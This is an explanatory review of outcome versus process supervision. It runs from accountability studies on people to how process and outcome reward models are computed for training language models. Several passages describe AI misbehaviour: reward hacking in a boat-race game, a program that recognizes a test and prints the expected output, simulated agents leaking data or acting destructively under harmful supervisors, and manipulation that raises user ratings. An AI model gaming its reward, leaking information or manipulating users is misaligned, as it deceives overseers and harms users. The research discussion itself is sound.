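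The process group's last place is surprising, because its scores rewarded behavior that had previously been associated with accuracy. In all three groups, forecasters who reported using the methods from the course were still more accurate. Perhaps careful people had always behaved this way more often, and the behavior was more a sign of their care than a cause of their accuracy. Rewarding it would then encourage the behavior without improving accuracy much.

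The course may also have been less useful than in earlier years. Some people who were accountable for outcomes had not taken it, and their average forecast was as good as that of the trained outcome group. This makes the tournament a less decisive test of process accountability, because better steps might have given a different result. Chang and colleagues acknowledge this, but add that few organizations test their own guidelines as thoroughly.

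Outcome accountability also did better in a 1999 flight simulator experiment that Chang and colleagues cite. Pilots held accountable for outcomes improvised more skillfully when conditions changed than pilots held accountable for process. Forecasters and pilots both get clear feedback, but people learn less from feedback when luck plays a larger part. *Accounting For The Situational Context Of Accountability* (2017), a dissertation supervised by Philip Tetlock, one of Chang's co-authors, found that accountability generally didn't improve performance on highly random or politically charged tasks, and sometimes made it worse.

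### When the monitoring stops

Hand washing in hospitals should suit process supervision, because everyone knows the right step and an infection is hard to trace to one person's hands. Yet caregivers, on average, wash their hands on fewer than half the occasions when they should. In *Motivating Process Compliance Through Individual Electronic Monitoring*, Staats, Dai and colleagues (2017) studied hospitals that used radio signals to track whether each caregiver washed. Infection Control Today reported that the system captured more than 20 million occasions for washing among more than 5,200 caregivers at 42 hospitals.

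Hand-washing increased at first and then gradually declined while monitoring continued. After three years it was back to its level in the first month of monitoring, according to KevinMD's *Solving health care's hand-washing puzzle* (2018). That was still above the level before monitoring began, and the researchers calculated that the decline would take ten years to erase the gain.

Some units stopped tracking individuals but left the sensors on the soap dispensers, so Staats and colleagues could still measure handwashing. They found that it fell below its level before monitoring began.

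Monitoring may have weakened the caregivers' own motivation. If they came to think of washing as something they did for the system, they had less reason to do it once nobody was checking. But staff may also have taken the end of monitoring as a sign that managers no longer cared. Or the units that stopped monitoring could have been different from the start, perhaps because their managers were less committed to hygiene. The fall in washing is a reason for caution about removing supervision, but it doesn't show which explanation is right.

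To check for a similar loss of motivation, Fryer asked pupils how much they enjoyed their schoolwork, and found little sign that the payments had reduced their enjoyment. But the payments had barely changed what pupils did, so this was a weak test.

### Who knows the right steps

These results may differ largely because of who knew how to do the work well. Rewarding people for steps shows them what to do, which helps if they don't know and the person designing the reward does. A second grader can earn money for reading without knowing how reading improves test scores. Similarly, the input contract in India may have helped less qualified providers keep up by specifying what good care involved.

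A reward for results leaves people to use their own judgment. This helps when they know more than the person who designed the reward, like Prendergast's manager in Armenia, or can learn more, like the forecasters with their months of feedback. Skill matters for the same reason, although the evidence from India is tentative. Only the tournament compared people with and without training under the same reward, and the training made no clear difference to the average forecast. A direct test of Fryer's first explanation would be to pay two groups of pupils for their scores and teach only one group how to study.

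The caregivers showed that knowing the right step isn't enough to make people keep taking it. But no trial here stopped both kinds of reward and compared what people did afterward. The forecasters' advantage from outcome accountability grew while they were still being scored, so it may reflect what they had learned, which could last, or their effort to score well, which might end when the scoring did.

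## What carries over from employees to trained models

Agency theory uses a few assumptions to explain how employees behave. According to Eisenhardt's 1989 review, it assumes that people pursue their own interests, dislike risk and have a limited ability to reason. It also assumes that their goals partly differ from those of their employer, who can't see everything they do but can pay to find out more. A finding about employees should carry over to language model training only if the assumptions behind it hold there too.

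Some researchers apply the theory directly. *Getting In Contract with Large Language Models* (2025) treats a firm as the principal and a language model as an agent whose actions the firm can't fully verify. Checking the model's output then serves the function of a management board. *Governing AI Agents* (2025) adds that a principal who controls an agent too tightly loses the benefit of delegating. These comparisons fit the supervisor better than the agent, because a model differs from an employee in its goals and in how rewards affect it.

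### Where the conflict of interest comes from

Employees have their own interests, and a firm uses its pay plan to bring those interests closer to its own. LaCroix (2026) argues in *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* that an AI system has no inherent values to conflict with anyone's, because its developers program its objectives. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018) draw the same contrast in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*. In principle, the system shares its designer's goal, so nobody should need to pay it to cooperate.

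The designer of an AI system can't write its goal down completely. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield compare a reward to a contract, which always leaves something out. An agreement to deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday for $200 doesn't cover what happens if a hurricane destroys the crop or the peas are rotten. Rewards have gaps for similar reasons. Designers can't foresee every situation, details take effort to specify, and nobody knows how to express some goals as rewards. When OpenAI rewarded a system for points in a boat-racing video game, the system scored highly by going in circles to hit targets and never finished the race.

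A pay plan responds to an existing conflict of interest, while a reward can create one. This makes a bad measure more dangerous in training than in employment. A salesperson on a badly designed commission plan still has other reasons to treat customers decently, but a system trained from scratch on a badly designed reward has no other source of good behavior. Language models fall in between, because they imitate a great deal of human writing before reinforcement learning begins and may pick up good and bad habits from it.

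### No premium for risk

A model doesn't need extra pay for bearing the risk of unlucky scores. Eisenhardt noted in 1985 that without such a premium, the choice between behavior control and output control depends only on which is cheaper to measure. Harris and Raviv (1979) found that monitoring the actions of an agent who is indifferent to risk brings no gain. Likewise, if *r* is zero in Holmström's formula, the best share *b* is 1, so the salesperson should keep every extra dollar. In the extreme version, which economists call selling the firm to the agent, the agent pays a fixed sum and keeps whatever the business earns, and so has every reason to run it well.

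This theory would justify rewarding a model's results and ignoring its steps only if the measured result were the one the principal wants. Someone who buys a firm receives its actual profits, while a model in training receives only a score. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield argue that selling the firm to a robot would mean giving it a complete account of what people value, which designers can't write. The case for supervising a model's steps therefore has to rest on the gap between the score and the goal, not on risk.

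Luck still costs something, because random errors in scoring slow down learning. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, analyzed training with a checker that sometimes rejects correct solutions and accepts wrong ones. They summarize its usefulness as

*J* = (share of correct solutions it accepts) − (share of wrong solutions it accepts)

In one mathematical model of training, *J* is the share of correct solutions a checker accepts minus the share of wrong solutions it accepts. Wrong solutions die out if *J* is above zero and take over if it is below. The size of *J* mainly affects how fast this happens. Suppose a checker rejects 20% of correct solutions but never accepts a wrong one, so *J* is 0.8. If it also accepted 40% of wrong solutions, *J* would be 0.4, and late in training the trained model would take about twice as long to reach a given low error rate. In experiments,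 a small model writing Python programs switched from learning to unlearning at *J* = 0, as predicted.

*An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) reports a similar tolerance for errors. The peak average score on software tests was 0.892 when the checker made each kind of error 5% of the time, and 0.869 at 30%, an error rate few employees would accept in a bonus plan. The peak was still 0.781 at 50%, where the checker's verdicts carried no information, so the model could probably do much of the task already. Most of these figures come from a single run.

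### Selection in place of incentive

Random errors tend to average out over many attempts, but consistent ones don't. Rad and colleagues compare training to natural selection, in which kinds of answer that score above average become more common. A checker might accept 90% of correct programs and 5% of ordinary wrong ones, but always accept a program that recognizes the test and prints the expected output. At first *J* is high because this trick is rare. But the trick scores better on average than correct programs do, so once the model has found it, further training can make it more common until it dominates.

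A pay plan, by contrast, changes what employees find worthwhile for as long as it lasts. A salesperson who exploits a loophole in a commission plan usually knows it is a loophole, and loses the reason to use it when the firm closes it. Immorlica and Talgam-Cohen (2026), in *Teaming Up with AI*, note that money can align workers with a firm's goals, whereas an AI agent's response to incentives depends on how developers trained it.

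Training changes the model's weights, so a trick learned from a flawed reward can persist after the rewards stop. Correcting the scoring rule does nothing until developers train the model again. Unlike firms, developers can also go back to a copy saved before the trick appeared.

Retraining may not fully undo what a system learned first. *Thoughts on “Process-Based Supervision”*, a post on the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research, suggests that if several motives would have earned the same rewards, a system may keep the first one it found. This is a conjecture about one possible design for future systems, but it gives developers a reason to fix a reward before training rather than after.

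The difference between incentive and selection also makes the poor results of New York's pupils in Fryer's school experiments weak evidence against outcome rewards for models. The pupils wanted higher scores but couldn't say how to get them. A model doesn't need to know how, because the training algorithm strengthens whatever produced its high-scoring attempts.

A person can respond to an offer of money for something they have never done, but in Rad and colleagues' model, training can't strengthen a kind of solution that never appears. If every attempt at a problem fails, a trained model learns nothing from a reward for the final answer, though it might learn from credit for good steps along the way.

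### Cheap records of the work

Ouchi's warehouse foreman had to walk the floor to see what people were doing. Liu (2026) points out in *The Organizational Behavior of Agentic AI* that developers can log an AI agent's every prompt, tool call and output, a level of detail that firms rarely have about people. A second model can read the log at low cost. There is also little reason to expect agents to resent being closely watched. In Ouchi's account, employees do, and their resentment makes even closer supervision necessary.

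A second reader may not be independent, though. Liu compared a single agent with a chain of agents that planned, solved, reviewed and wrote up tasks such as software repair and legal review. With commercial models, the chain averaged 89 for quality and the single agent 92, and by Liu's measure the chain's coordination overhead was about nine times as high. With weaker open-source models, the chain did better, 76 to 69. Each average comes from only 8 to 12 runs, so the differences may be due to chance. Still, Liu plausibly suggests that review can fail because the reviewer may share the original error, especially if it is the same model looking at the same evidence.

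The contents of the log matter too. A record of payments or edited files shows the work itself, but private reasoning text may not match the computation that produced the answer. *Thoughts on “Process-Based Supervision”* calls the assumption that the printed steps are the only relevant process a hope, not a plan. Ease of observation is therefore an advantage for supervising actions, but a less certain one for supervising reasoning.

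Liu calls agentic AI a "partial organizational analogue." Like firms, groups of agents divide work, hand it over and follow routines, but these patterns depend on prompts, memory and permissions rather than motivation, identity or trust. In Liu's simulation of 8,000 invented tasks, pipelines, hierarchies and committees all did worse than a single agent, while agents that shared a memory did better. These results depend partly on the penalties Liu assigned to handing over work, so the simulation illustrates the argument more than it tests it.

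### Instilling values and confirming them

The research laboratory Ouchi describes relied on scientists who already shared its values. Eisenhardt explains that an organization can tolerate imprecise evaluation when its members roughly share its goals. Developers may have an advantage over firms because they can train values into a model instead of searching for people who hold them, but they have more trouble finding out whether the training worked.

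Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield illustrate the role of shared values with the example of a person paid to carry boxes across a room. If a vase is in the way, the person walks around it, even though the contract doesn't mention vases. Law and custom fill the gap, because someone who breaks the vase may have to pay for it, lose future work or feel ashamed. A robot rewarded only for moving boxes will make no effort to avoid the vase. The example predates today's language models, which have learned from text that people don't want their vases broken. But a model has no wages to lose, and whether it acts on what it has learned depends on how it is trained.

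Firms can learn something about applicants from what they have already done. In a classic economic model by Michael Spence, education reveals ability because it is harder for less able people to obtain. A model can say it cares about vases just as easily when it doesn't. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield wonder whether a system could signal its goals by being willing to ask for human input, since being overruled sets back a system more if its goals differ from ours. But they note that the system could ask only about decisions where it expects the human to agree.

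Good behavior in one setting may not carry over to another either. In *Workerville*, Luo, Mao and colleagues (2026) gave six models 210 simulated work tasks under 16 sets of conditions. The supervisor's messages, the messages from AI agents acting as colleagues, and the model's memory of earlier work could each be protective, neutral or harmful. AI judges, guided by human-labeled examples, decided from the record whether the model had leaked information, done something destructive or failed to do the work properly. With all three influences neutral, the models did at least one of these things in 26.7% of episodes.

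| Change in conditions | Change in unsafe episodes (percentage points) | Models that moved in this direction |
|---|---|---|
| Supervisor harmful instead of protective | +42.7 | 6 of 6 |
| Colleagues harmful instead of protective | +39.8 | 6 of 6 |
| Memory harmful instead of protective | +33.5 | 6 of 6 |
| Protective colleagues added to a harmful supervisor | −5.8 | 3 of 6 |
| Protective supervisor and colleagues added to a harmful memory | +14.5 | 6 of 6 |

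Leaks rose from 16.5% with no harmful influence to 60.1% with two, then fell to 50.3% with all three, so the effects of the influences didn't simply add up.

Luo and colleagues compare the first three results to research showing that employees misbehave more under abusive bosses and among badly behaved colleagues. The resemblance may be shallow. That research explains the misconduct partly as retaliation against the boss. In *Workerville*, the harmful supervisor asked the model to skip approvals or disclose restricted material, so a model that did so may just have been obeying. Luo and colleagues also say that human motives such as resentment can't explain the last row of the table, where protective company made things worse.

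The experiment varied the models' circumstances but not their weights, so it does not show how rewards change a model. It does suggest that training had not given these models values that held up under pressure. A developer who relies on shared values, as Ouchi's laboratory did, would have to test those values in many more situations than an ordinary job interview covers.

### Disputes over the comparison

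The economist Robin Hanson has argued that agency theory is evidence against some scenarios in which delegating work to AI ends in disaster, because the theory doesn't predict losses on that scale. But very few of its models have a principal who is less capable than the agent, and most assume that the principal knows every action the agent could take. OpenAI's designers lacked that foresight when their boat went around in circles. One reply is that real employers are often caught unawares too. Economists could build this into their models, but the predicted losses would then depend mostly on how much they assumed the principal would miss.

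*Thoughts on “Process-Based Supervision”* raises a different objection, that supervising steps is much stranger than managing an employee who doesn't care about the firm. In the version it discusses, described by Holden Karnofsky, a writer on AI risk, training scores a proposed step by how good it looks to an auditor before it is taken, and never by what happens next. Real employees, even lazy ones, know they will see their boss next week, but an employee with motives to match this training would write each email believing that the world was about to end and that the boss would then judge the email at the gates of heaven.

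This is a fair description of what such training rewards, so studies of how employees respond to monitoring are weak evidence of how a model would respond. But in some process supervision, developers add up the rewards for a whole sequence of steps, so that an early step earns credit for the later ones it makes possible. People also sometimes work under something like Karnofsky's version. In an engineering exam with marks for method, for example, the examiner judges each line of a bridge calculation without building the bridge to test it.

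The trained model may also be less strange than the training method. According to the same post, a capable system would probably come to care about the future anyway, because predicting a step's consequences helps it predict whether the auditor will approve.

The objection also changes little about the supervisor's problem as management researchers describe it. In one of the post's examples, an AI system designing an airplane proposes asking the bolt supplier what temperature its factory uses to temper steel. An auditor who hasn't followed the project can't tell whether this is an excellent question or a waste of time. Ouchi's laboratory managers had the same difficulty judging their scientists' work, and what the scientists wanted wasn't the cause.

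## How step rewards and answer rewards are computed

The laboratory managers in Ouchi's example could not judge a scientist's steps, and they could not judge the results for many years. Math problems are much easier to supervise, because a program can check the final answer and a trained reader can usually follow the working. Much of the research on step rewards therefore uses math problems.

A model writes many solutions to each problem, and a person or a program labels them. A reward model then learns to predict the labels. Outcome and process supervision differ mainly in the labels.

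### Labels and scores

Lightman and colleagues first trained their solution-writing model to put each step on its own line, so that each label could refer to a specific piece of text. A program labels solutions for an ORM by comparing each final answer with the known one and recording 1 if they match and 0 if they don't. Uesato and colleagues attached this label to every step, so each line of a solution with the right answer counted as correct, even if it contained a mistake.

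For a PRM, people have to read the solutions. Uesato and colleagues asked readers to find the first major mistake, a step that states something incorrect or that the solver would have to undo to reach the right solution. Steps before the mistake count as correct, and the mistake and all later steps count as incorrect. The readers marked 1,560 solutions, which gave 9,856 step labels.

Lightman and colleagues collected about 800,000 step labels on 75,000 solutions, but they labeled each solution only up to the first incorrect step. This keeps the comparison with outcome supervision simple. For a wrong solution, both methods give the reward model a signal that there is a mistake, and the step labels add only its location.

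Either kind of reward model can output a probability *p* after each step that the label is "correct." Training adjusts its weights to reduce the penalty

−[ *y* · log *p* + (1 − *y*) · log(1 − *p*) ]

added up over the steps, where *y* is the label. A score of 0.9 costs 0.11 if the label is 1 and 2.30 if the label is 0. If similar steps have different labels, the penalty is lowest when *p* equals the share of them labeled 1.

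Suppose a model is asked how much a woman earns in two weeks if she makes $20 an hour and works 8 hours a day, 5 days a week. It writes the four steps below. The scores in the last column are invented to illustrate what a PRM trained on labels like Lightman and colleagues' might give.

| Step | Outcome label | Step label, Uesato and colleagues | Step label, Lightman and colleagues | PRM score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
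| 1. She works 5 × 2 = 10 days. | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.98 |
| 2. She works 10 + 8 = 80 hours. | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.20 |
| 3. She earns 80 × $20 = $1,600. | 1 | 0 | none | 0.95 |
| 4. The answer is $1,600. | 1 | 0 | none | 0.90 |

Step 2 adds where it should multiply and then gets the sum wrong. The two errors cancel, so the final answer is right and the outcome reward is 1. Steps 3 and 4 can still score well, because each follows from the step before it.

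Lightman and colleagues define a solution's score as the probability that every step is correct, and compute it by multiplying the step scores. Here the score is 0.98 × 0.20 × 0.95 × 0.90, or about 0.17. If another solution had the correct multiplication and its step 2 scored 0.97, with the other scores unchanged, its score would be about 0.81. The PRM would therefore rank the sound solution higher, while checking only the answer would not distinguish the two.

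An ORM might give the flawed solution less than full marks, because it predicts the label without seeing the known answer, and a line like "10 + 8 = 80" may resemble lines that usually led to wrong answers.

Multiplying also penalizes longer solutions. Four steps that each score 0.97 give a product of 0.89, but twenty give only 0.54. *Math-Shepherd* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2023) instead uses the lowest step score, which would be 0.97 for both solutions and 0.20 for the flawed one. Multiplying makes less sense with labels like those of Uesato and colleagues. Each score already covers all the steps so far, so the product would count the same doubt several times.

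### Choosing solutions or training on them

Uesato and colleagues generated 96 solutions to each problem, added up the scores of those that agreed on a final answer, and chose the answer with the largest total. This worked slightly better than keeping the solution that scored highest. For example, three solutions that score 0.3 each and answer $1,600 would total 0.9 and beat a single solution that scores 0.8 and answers $360.

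They also trained the solution-writing model in three ways, each of which collects good solutions for the model to imitate. The first keeps solutions with the right final answer. In the second, the model writes 96 complete solutions and imitates the one that the ORM scores highest. In the third, the model writes a solution one line at a time. It writes 96 candidates for the next step, adds the one that the PRM scores highest, and repeats this for up to 15 steps.

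With the answer check, the wages solution could become an example for the model to imitate. The PRM would probably rank step 2 below a candidate that multiplied correctly, if the model wrote one.

### Step labels without human readers

Human step labels are expensive, so Wang and colleagues replaced the readers with a program. They define the quality of a step as its potential to lead to the correct answer. To measure it, a model called the completer takes the solution up to that step and finishes it several times. If *N* is the number of continuations, there are two ways to compute the label:

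- soft label = (continuations that reach the right answer) / *N*
- hard label = 1 if at least one continuation reaches the right answer, and 0 otherwise

Suppose the completer generates eight continuations from step 2 of the wages problem. Five use the figure of 80 hours and reach $1,600. The other three redo the addition, get 18 hours and answer $360. These three correct additions lower the soft label for the wrong step to 5/8, or 0.625. The hard label is 1, the same as for a perfect step.

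These labels predict the outcome from partway through a solution, not whether a step is sound. The reward model trained on them is still called a PRM because it scores every step. The labels also depend on the completer. A strong completer may recover from a bad step, and a weak one may fail after a good step because the rest of the problem is too hard for it.

Wang and colleagues compared the automatic labels with their own judgments of 160 steps from grade-school problems. With four continuations per step from a 70-billion-parameter model, the hard labels matched their judgments 86% of the time. Agreement fell as the number of continuations rose, because each extra continuation gives a wrong step another chance to reach the right answer. If each continuation from a wrong step has a 20% chance of reaching the right answer, at least one does so 59% of the time with four continuations and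 83% with eight. The main training set used hard labels with eight continuations from a much smaller model, so its labels may have matched human judgments less than 86% of the time.

Soft labels avoid that problem. They also came closer to the human labels as the number of continuations increased. *Multi-step Problem Solving Through a Verifier* (2024) trains a reward model to predict the percentages directly. However, a more precise percentage is still an estimate of how often the completer succeeds.

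An ORM can estimate the same quantity without continuations. Because it is trained with the final label on every step, its best prediction after a step is the share of solutions starting that way that end correctly. *AutoPSV* (2024) states this as a theorem and uses it to label steps. It trains a verifier on outcomes, then looks for the first step where the verifier's confidence falls by more than a set proportion. If confidence fell 31% at step 2, from 0.90 to 0.625, a 25% threshold would catch the error but a 50% threshold would miss it.

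### Rewards from a ratio of two models

Labeling steps automatically takes a lot of computing. If a solution has ten steps and each needs eight continuations, the completer has to write 80 continuations. In *Free Process Rewards without Process Labels*, Yuan, Li and colleagues (2024) estimate that this method takes about 39 times as much computing in total as training an ORM. They derive step rewards from outcome labels alone, so researchers call these rewards implicit.

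Their method uses two copies of a language model. One copy, the reference, stays fixed. Training changes the other so that it assigns a higher probability than the reference does to solutions with right answers, and a lower probability to the rest. The score of a solution is

β · log( probability under the trained copy / probability under the reference )

where β is a constant that sets the scale. A text's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so the logarithm splits into a sum with one term for each token. Each term is that token's reward. With β at 0.05, a token to which the trained copy gives a probability of 0.30 and the reference 0.10 earns 0.05 × log 3, or about 0.055. If the trained copy gives it only 0.05, it loses about 0.035.

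Yuan and colleagues prove that the running total of these rewards is a kind of average of the final score over all the ways the reference might continue:

running total = β · log( average of e^(final score / β) )

The reward for a step is how much the step changes the expected outcome. The running total of these rewards always lies between the average final score of the possible continuations, which corresponds to a soft label, and the maximum, which corresponds to a hard label. For example, if five of eight equally likely continuations had a final score of 1 and three had 0, the total would be 0.73 with β at 1 and 0.98 with β at 0.05.

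So this method also predicts outcomes. If solutions containing "10 + 8 = 80" reached the right answer as often as others, the reward model wouldn't learn to penalize that line. When Yuan and colleagues added step labels from *Math-Shepherd*'s method, their reward model didn't improve, which would be expected if the two methods provide much the same information.

*Process Reinforcement through Implicit Rewards* (Cui, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) builds a training method called PRIME on these rewards. In each round, the model writes four solutions to each problem and a program checks them. The results update the reward model, and the token rewards and answer rewards together update the solution-writing model. The reward model is updated repeatedly because a fixed one becomes less accurate as the solutions change. Updating a PRM based on human labels would mean hiring readers for every round,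 whereas PRIME needs only the answer checks it already has.

*Implicit Turn-Wise Policy Optimization for Proactive User-LLM Interaction* (2026) cites a theoretical analysis in which implicit token rewards fit the training data as well as an explicit process reward model (PRM) does but often generalize poorly to unfamiliar material.

### Spreading one reward over many steps

If a long solution receives a single reward at the end, the training algorithm has to determine how much each step contributed. Researchers call this the credit assignment problem. Algorithms usually use the advantage, which measures how much better an action did than a baseline.

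Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a common algorithm for training reasoning models, uses the other attempts at the same problem as the baseline. Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision*, give its formula:

advantage = (reward − average reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group

If two of eight attempts are right, the average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Each right attempt then has an advantage of 1.73, and each wrong one has an advantage of −0.58. The algorithm applies an attempt's advantage to every token in it. If the flawed wages solution is one of the right attempts, training makes everything in it more likely, including "10 + 8 = 80".

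This crude method can still work, because errors in credit tend to average out. Suppose half the attempts contain a sound step and succeed 60% of the time, while the other half contain a faulty step and succeed 20% of the time. The average reward is 0.4, so each success gets +0.6 and each failure −0.4, before division by the standard deviation. Over many attempts, the sound step averages +0.2 and the faulty step −0.2. A single attempt can mislead, since the faulty step still gets +0.6 one time in five. But averaging can't correct the credit given to a faulty step that leads to the right answer as often as a sound one.

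Another algorithm, Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), commonly trains a value model to predict the eventual reward from each point in the text. A step can then receive credit when the prediction rises after it. The value model is often about as large as the model being trained, which adds to the computation required, and Cui and colleagues cite earlier evidence that it may not solve the problem.

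Step rewards are more informative, but the algorithm still has to combine them. The usual method credits each step with its own reward plus all later ones, which are often discounted. Without a discount, the steps of the wages solution would receive 3.03, 2.05, 1.85 and 0.90. The faulty step 2 gets more than the sound step 3 because it comes earlier.

*Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey, describes PURE, which replaces the sum with the minimum. Every step up to and including the worst one receives the lowest score, and later steps contribute nothing. Steps 1 and 2 would each get 0.20. This limits how much a few mistakenly high scores can raise the total, but step 1 gets step 2's low score even though it is sound.

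Adding up estimated chances of success can also favor the wrong solution, while adding up changes in the chance does not, as Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025) prove in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* For example, a completer might solve a problem 40% of the time. One approach to the problem is familiar but works only 60% of the time. The other always works if the solver knows how to finish it, but the completer usually doesn't know how. The table shows the completer's chance of success at each point as a skilled solver follows each approach.

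| Approach | After step 1 | After step 2 | After the answer | Sum of chances | Sum of changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 on average | 1.8 | +0.2 |
| Unfamiliar | 0.1 | 0.1 | 1.0 | 1.2 | +0.6 |

A model trained to maximize the sum of the chances would choose the familiar approach, although the unfamiliar one always gives the right answer. The changes in chance add up to the final result minus the starting chance of 0.4, so a model that maximizes them also maximizes the final result. This is why Yuan and colleagues define the step reward as a change. If the estimates are accurate, these rewards train the model toward the same goal as the answer reward. They can speed up learning, but they don't train the model to take sound steps that have no effect on the answer.

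Jia and colleagues proved that the sum of chances can fail, but not that it usually does. Wang and colleagues rewarded steps by their estimated potential and got better accuracy than with an ORM.

### When totals are enough

In process supervision, a reader assigns credit directly by marking each step. Jia and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, this gives only a modest advantage over outcome supervision, because a developer with enough solutions can work out approximately what each step was worth from the total reward for each solution.

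The idea resembles working out prices from shopping receipts that list the goods but print only the total. One receipt reveals little, but a large collection with different combinations of goods can pin down the price of each. Jia and colleagues fit a reward for each step so that the sums match the recorded totals as closely as possible, then give these estimates to an algorithm designed for step rewards. With high probability, the error in the estimated average reward of a new way of solving problems is at most a constant times

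√( *H*³ · *C* · log(*M*/δ) / *n* )

Here *H* is the number of steps, *n* the number of recorded solutions, *M* the number of reward functions under consideration, and δ the chance that the guarantee fails. Halving the error takes four times as many solutions. If *C* stays the same, doubling the number of steps can take eight times as many, which is a large increase but much slower than exponential growth.

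*C* measures coverage, or how well the recorded solutions represent the steps that the new method will take. Suppose a task has ten decisions with two options each, and the choices in the recorded solutions were random. If a new method always takes the first option, its full sequence appears in only one of every 1,024 recorded solutions, but each of its choices appears in half of them. *C* is then 2, not 1,024, as long as earlier choices don't change the situation at later decisions. Researchers had generally expected outcome supervision to need coverage of whole sequences.

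The proof has to deal with errors that cancel, such as a fitted reward that is too high for one step and too low for another. If different beginnings lead to the same situation and can have the same endings, a beginning whose fitted reward is wrong will eventually be followed by an ending that doesn't cancel the error. The totals then don't match, which reveals the error.

The theorem depends on several assumptions:

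- The developer has a fixed collection of solutions, gathered independently by a single method.
- Each recorded total equals the sum of the true step rewards.
- The true reward function is among those under consideration.
- The collection covers every step that the new method might take.

Coverage is a serious difficulty for language models. If the situation at each point is the whole text so far, two different beginnings never lead to the same situation. Jia and colleagues acknowledge that covering steps then amounts to covering whole sequences, so *C* in the example returns to 1,024. Process supervision has the same problem, so this doesn't make it the better method, but the guarantee may then require an impractical amount of data under either process or outcome supervision.

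The first assumption excludes ordinary reinforcement learning, in which the model keeps producing new solutions as it learns. *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Jia and colleagues, 2025) extends the analysis to that case and gives an algorithm that learns efficiently from outcomes if a suitable form of coverage is possible. The algorithm has to estimate the step rewards and plan its next attempts together, because a learner that fits the rewards first can get stuck repeating attempts from which it learns nothing.

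They also construct a two-step problem in which outcome rewards are far less efficient than step rewards. The reward depends on *d* unknown quantities. With step rewards, the number of attempts needed grows roughly with *d*², so doubling *d* about quadruples it. With outcome rewards, it grows at least exponentially with *d*. This example rules out a general claim that the two kinds of supervision are equally efficient, though ordinary reasoning tasks may not resemble it.

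Jia and colleagues suggest that any gap between the two in practice is probably due to weak algorithms rather than a fundamental lack of information. That conclusion applies only if the total reward is accurate. If a developer wants every step to be sound, the flawed wages solution should have a lower total than a sound one, but the answer check gives both a 1. With more solutions, the fitted step rewards would match the answer check more closely, but step 2 would lose reward only to the extent that such slips lead to wrong answers. A reader who marks step 2 as wrong adds information that the totals don't contain.

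## Correct answers from incorrect reasoning in mathematics

When only the final answer is graded, a model isn't penalized for a wrong step like "10 + 8 = 80" if it still reaches the right answer. In 2022, researchers at DeepMind measured how often models reach right answers through wrong steps under different kinds of training. OpenAI published a larger study of harder problems in 2023. The two studies' results seemed to conflict on whether judging steps produces more right answers, and later work has complicated both results.

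### Grade-school problems at DeepMind

Uesato and colleagues used a 70-billion-parameter language model and GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems with whole-number answers. Their most outcome-based model started with five worked examples in its prompt, then trained on its own solutions that reached the right answer. Their most process-based model learned to imitate solutions that people had written for about 7,100 problems. Each model wrote 96 solutions to every test problem and gave the most common answer.

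The outcome-trained model got 23.5% of the answers wrong and the process-trained model 22.3%. Outcome training required much less human work, because people had to supply only a number for each problem instead of a full solution.

The two models differed more in their reasoning than in their final answers. Two people checked the steps of solutions with right answers, using 200 problems for each model. Trace error, the share of these solutions with a wrong step, was 19.8% for the outcome-trained model and 11.4% for the process-trained one. On 1,000 problems, the outcome-trained model would get about 765 right, with a wrong step in about 151 of those solutions, and the process-trained model would get about 777 right, with a wrong step in about 89.

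The two checkers often disagreed, though. Both found a mistake in 7.9% of the outcome-trained model's solutions, and at least one did in 31.7%. For the process-trained model, the figures were 4.8% and 18.0%. These ranges overlap, so the size of the gap is uncertain, but the process-trained model had a lower error rate by both measures.

Both kinds of error fell when a reward model helped choose among the 96 solutions. In the table, the range in parentheses runs from the mistakes both people found to those that at least one of them found.

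| Starting point | Further training on | Solution chosen by | Trace error | Final-answer error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five examples | Right answers | Majority vote | 19.8% (7.9–31.7) | 23.5% |
| Human solutions | None | Majority vote | 11.4% (4.8–18.0) | 22.3% |
| Five examples | Right answers | ORM | 12.4% (2.1–22.8) | 16.6% |
| Five examples | ORM scores | ORM | 5.5% (2.6–8.4) | 13.8% |
| Human solutions | None | ORM | 4.4% (0.6–8.3) | 14.8% |
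| Human solutions | None | PRM | 3.5% (0.5–6.5) | 14.1% |
| Human solutions | Right answers | ORM | 3.7% (0.5–6.9) | 14.2% |
| Human solutions | ORM scores | ORM | 3.4% (0.0–6.8) | 12.7% |
| Human solutions | PRM scores | PRM | 3.8% (0.5–7.1) | 12.9% |

Much of the benefit seems to come from imitating human solutions. Among models that first learned to imitate them, trace error after further training was between 3.4% and 3.8%, whether that training used right answers, ORM scores or PRM scores. Uesato and colleagues say in their summary that the lowest trace error for any model trained directly on right answers was 12.4%, but that applies only to models that hadn't first imitated human solutions.

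It is also unclear whether outcome training creates bad reasoning or just leaves it in place. When Uesato and colleagues added outcome training to the model that had been trained to imitate people, its trace error under majority voting rose only from 11.4% to 12.1%, which could be chance. They didn't report the five-example model's trace error before training, but they mention that its early solutions contained many wrong steps. This suggests that training on right answers mostly failed to remove existing mistakes.

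### An outcome judge that learned to check steps

Although an outcome-supervised reward model (ORM) learns only from final answers, training the five-example model on ORM scores unexpectedly gave less than half the trace error of training it directly on final answers.

To find out why, Uesato and colleagues compared the ORM's predictions on 913 steps with human step labels and with outcome labels. The predictions matched the human step labels 85% of the time, but matched the outcome labels, the kind used to train the ORM, only 77% of the time.

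Uesato and colleagues suspect that this gap arose because recognizing a sound step was easier for the ORM to learn than computing the answer. Timing could also explain part of the gap, since an error in the last line of a solution makes the outcome label mark every line as wrong, even though the error can't be predicted from the first line. But the results were similar for the final step alone, when the ORM has the whole solution.

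They warn that mathematics may be special here. A wrong step in a word problem usually leads to a wrong answer, so looking for wrong steps is a good way to predict whether the answer is right. In other domains, bad behavior can improve the measured outcome. An assistant that manipulates its users might get higher satisfaction ratings, and an ORM trained on those ratings could learn to give manipulation high scores.

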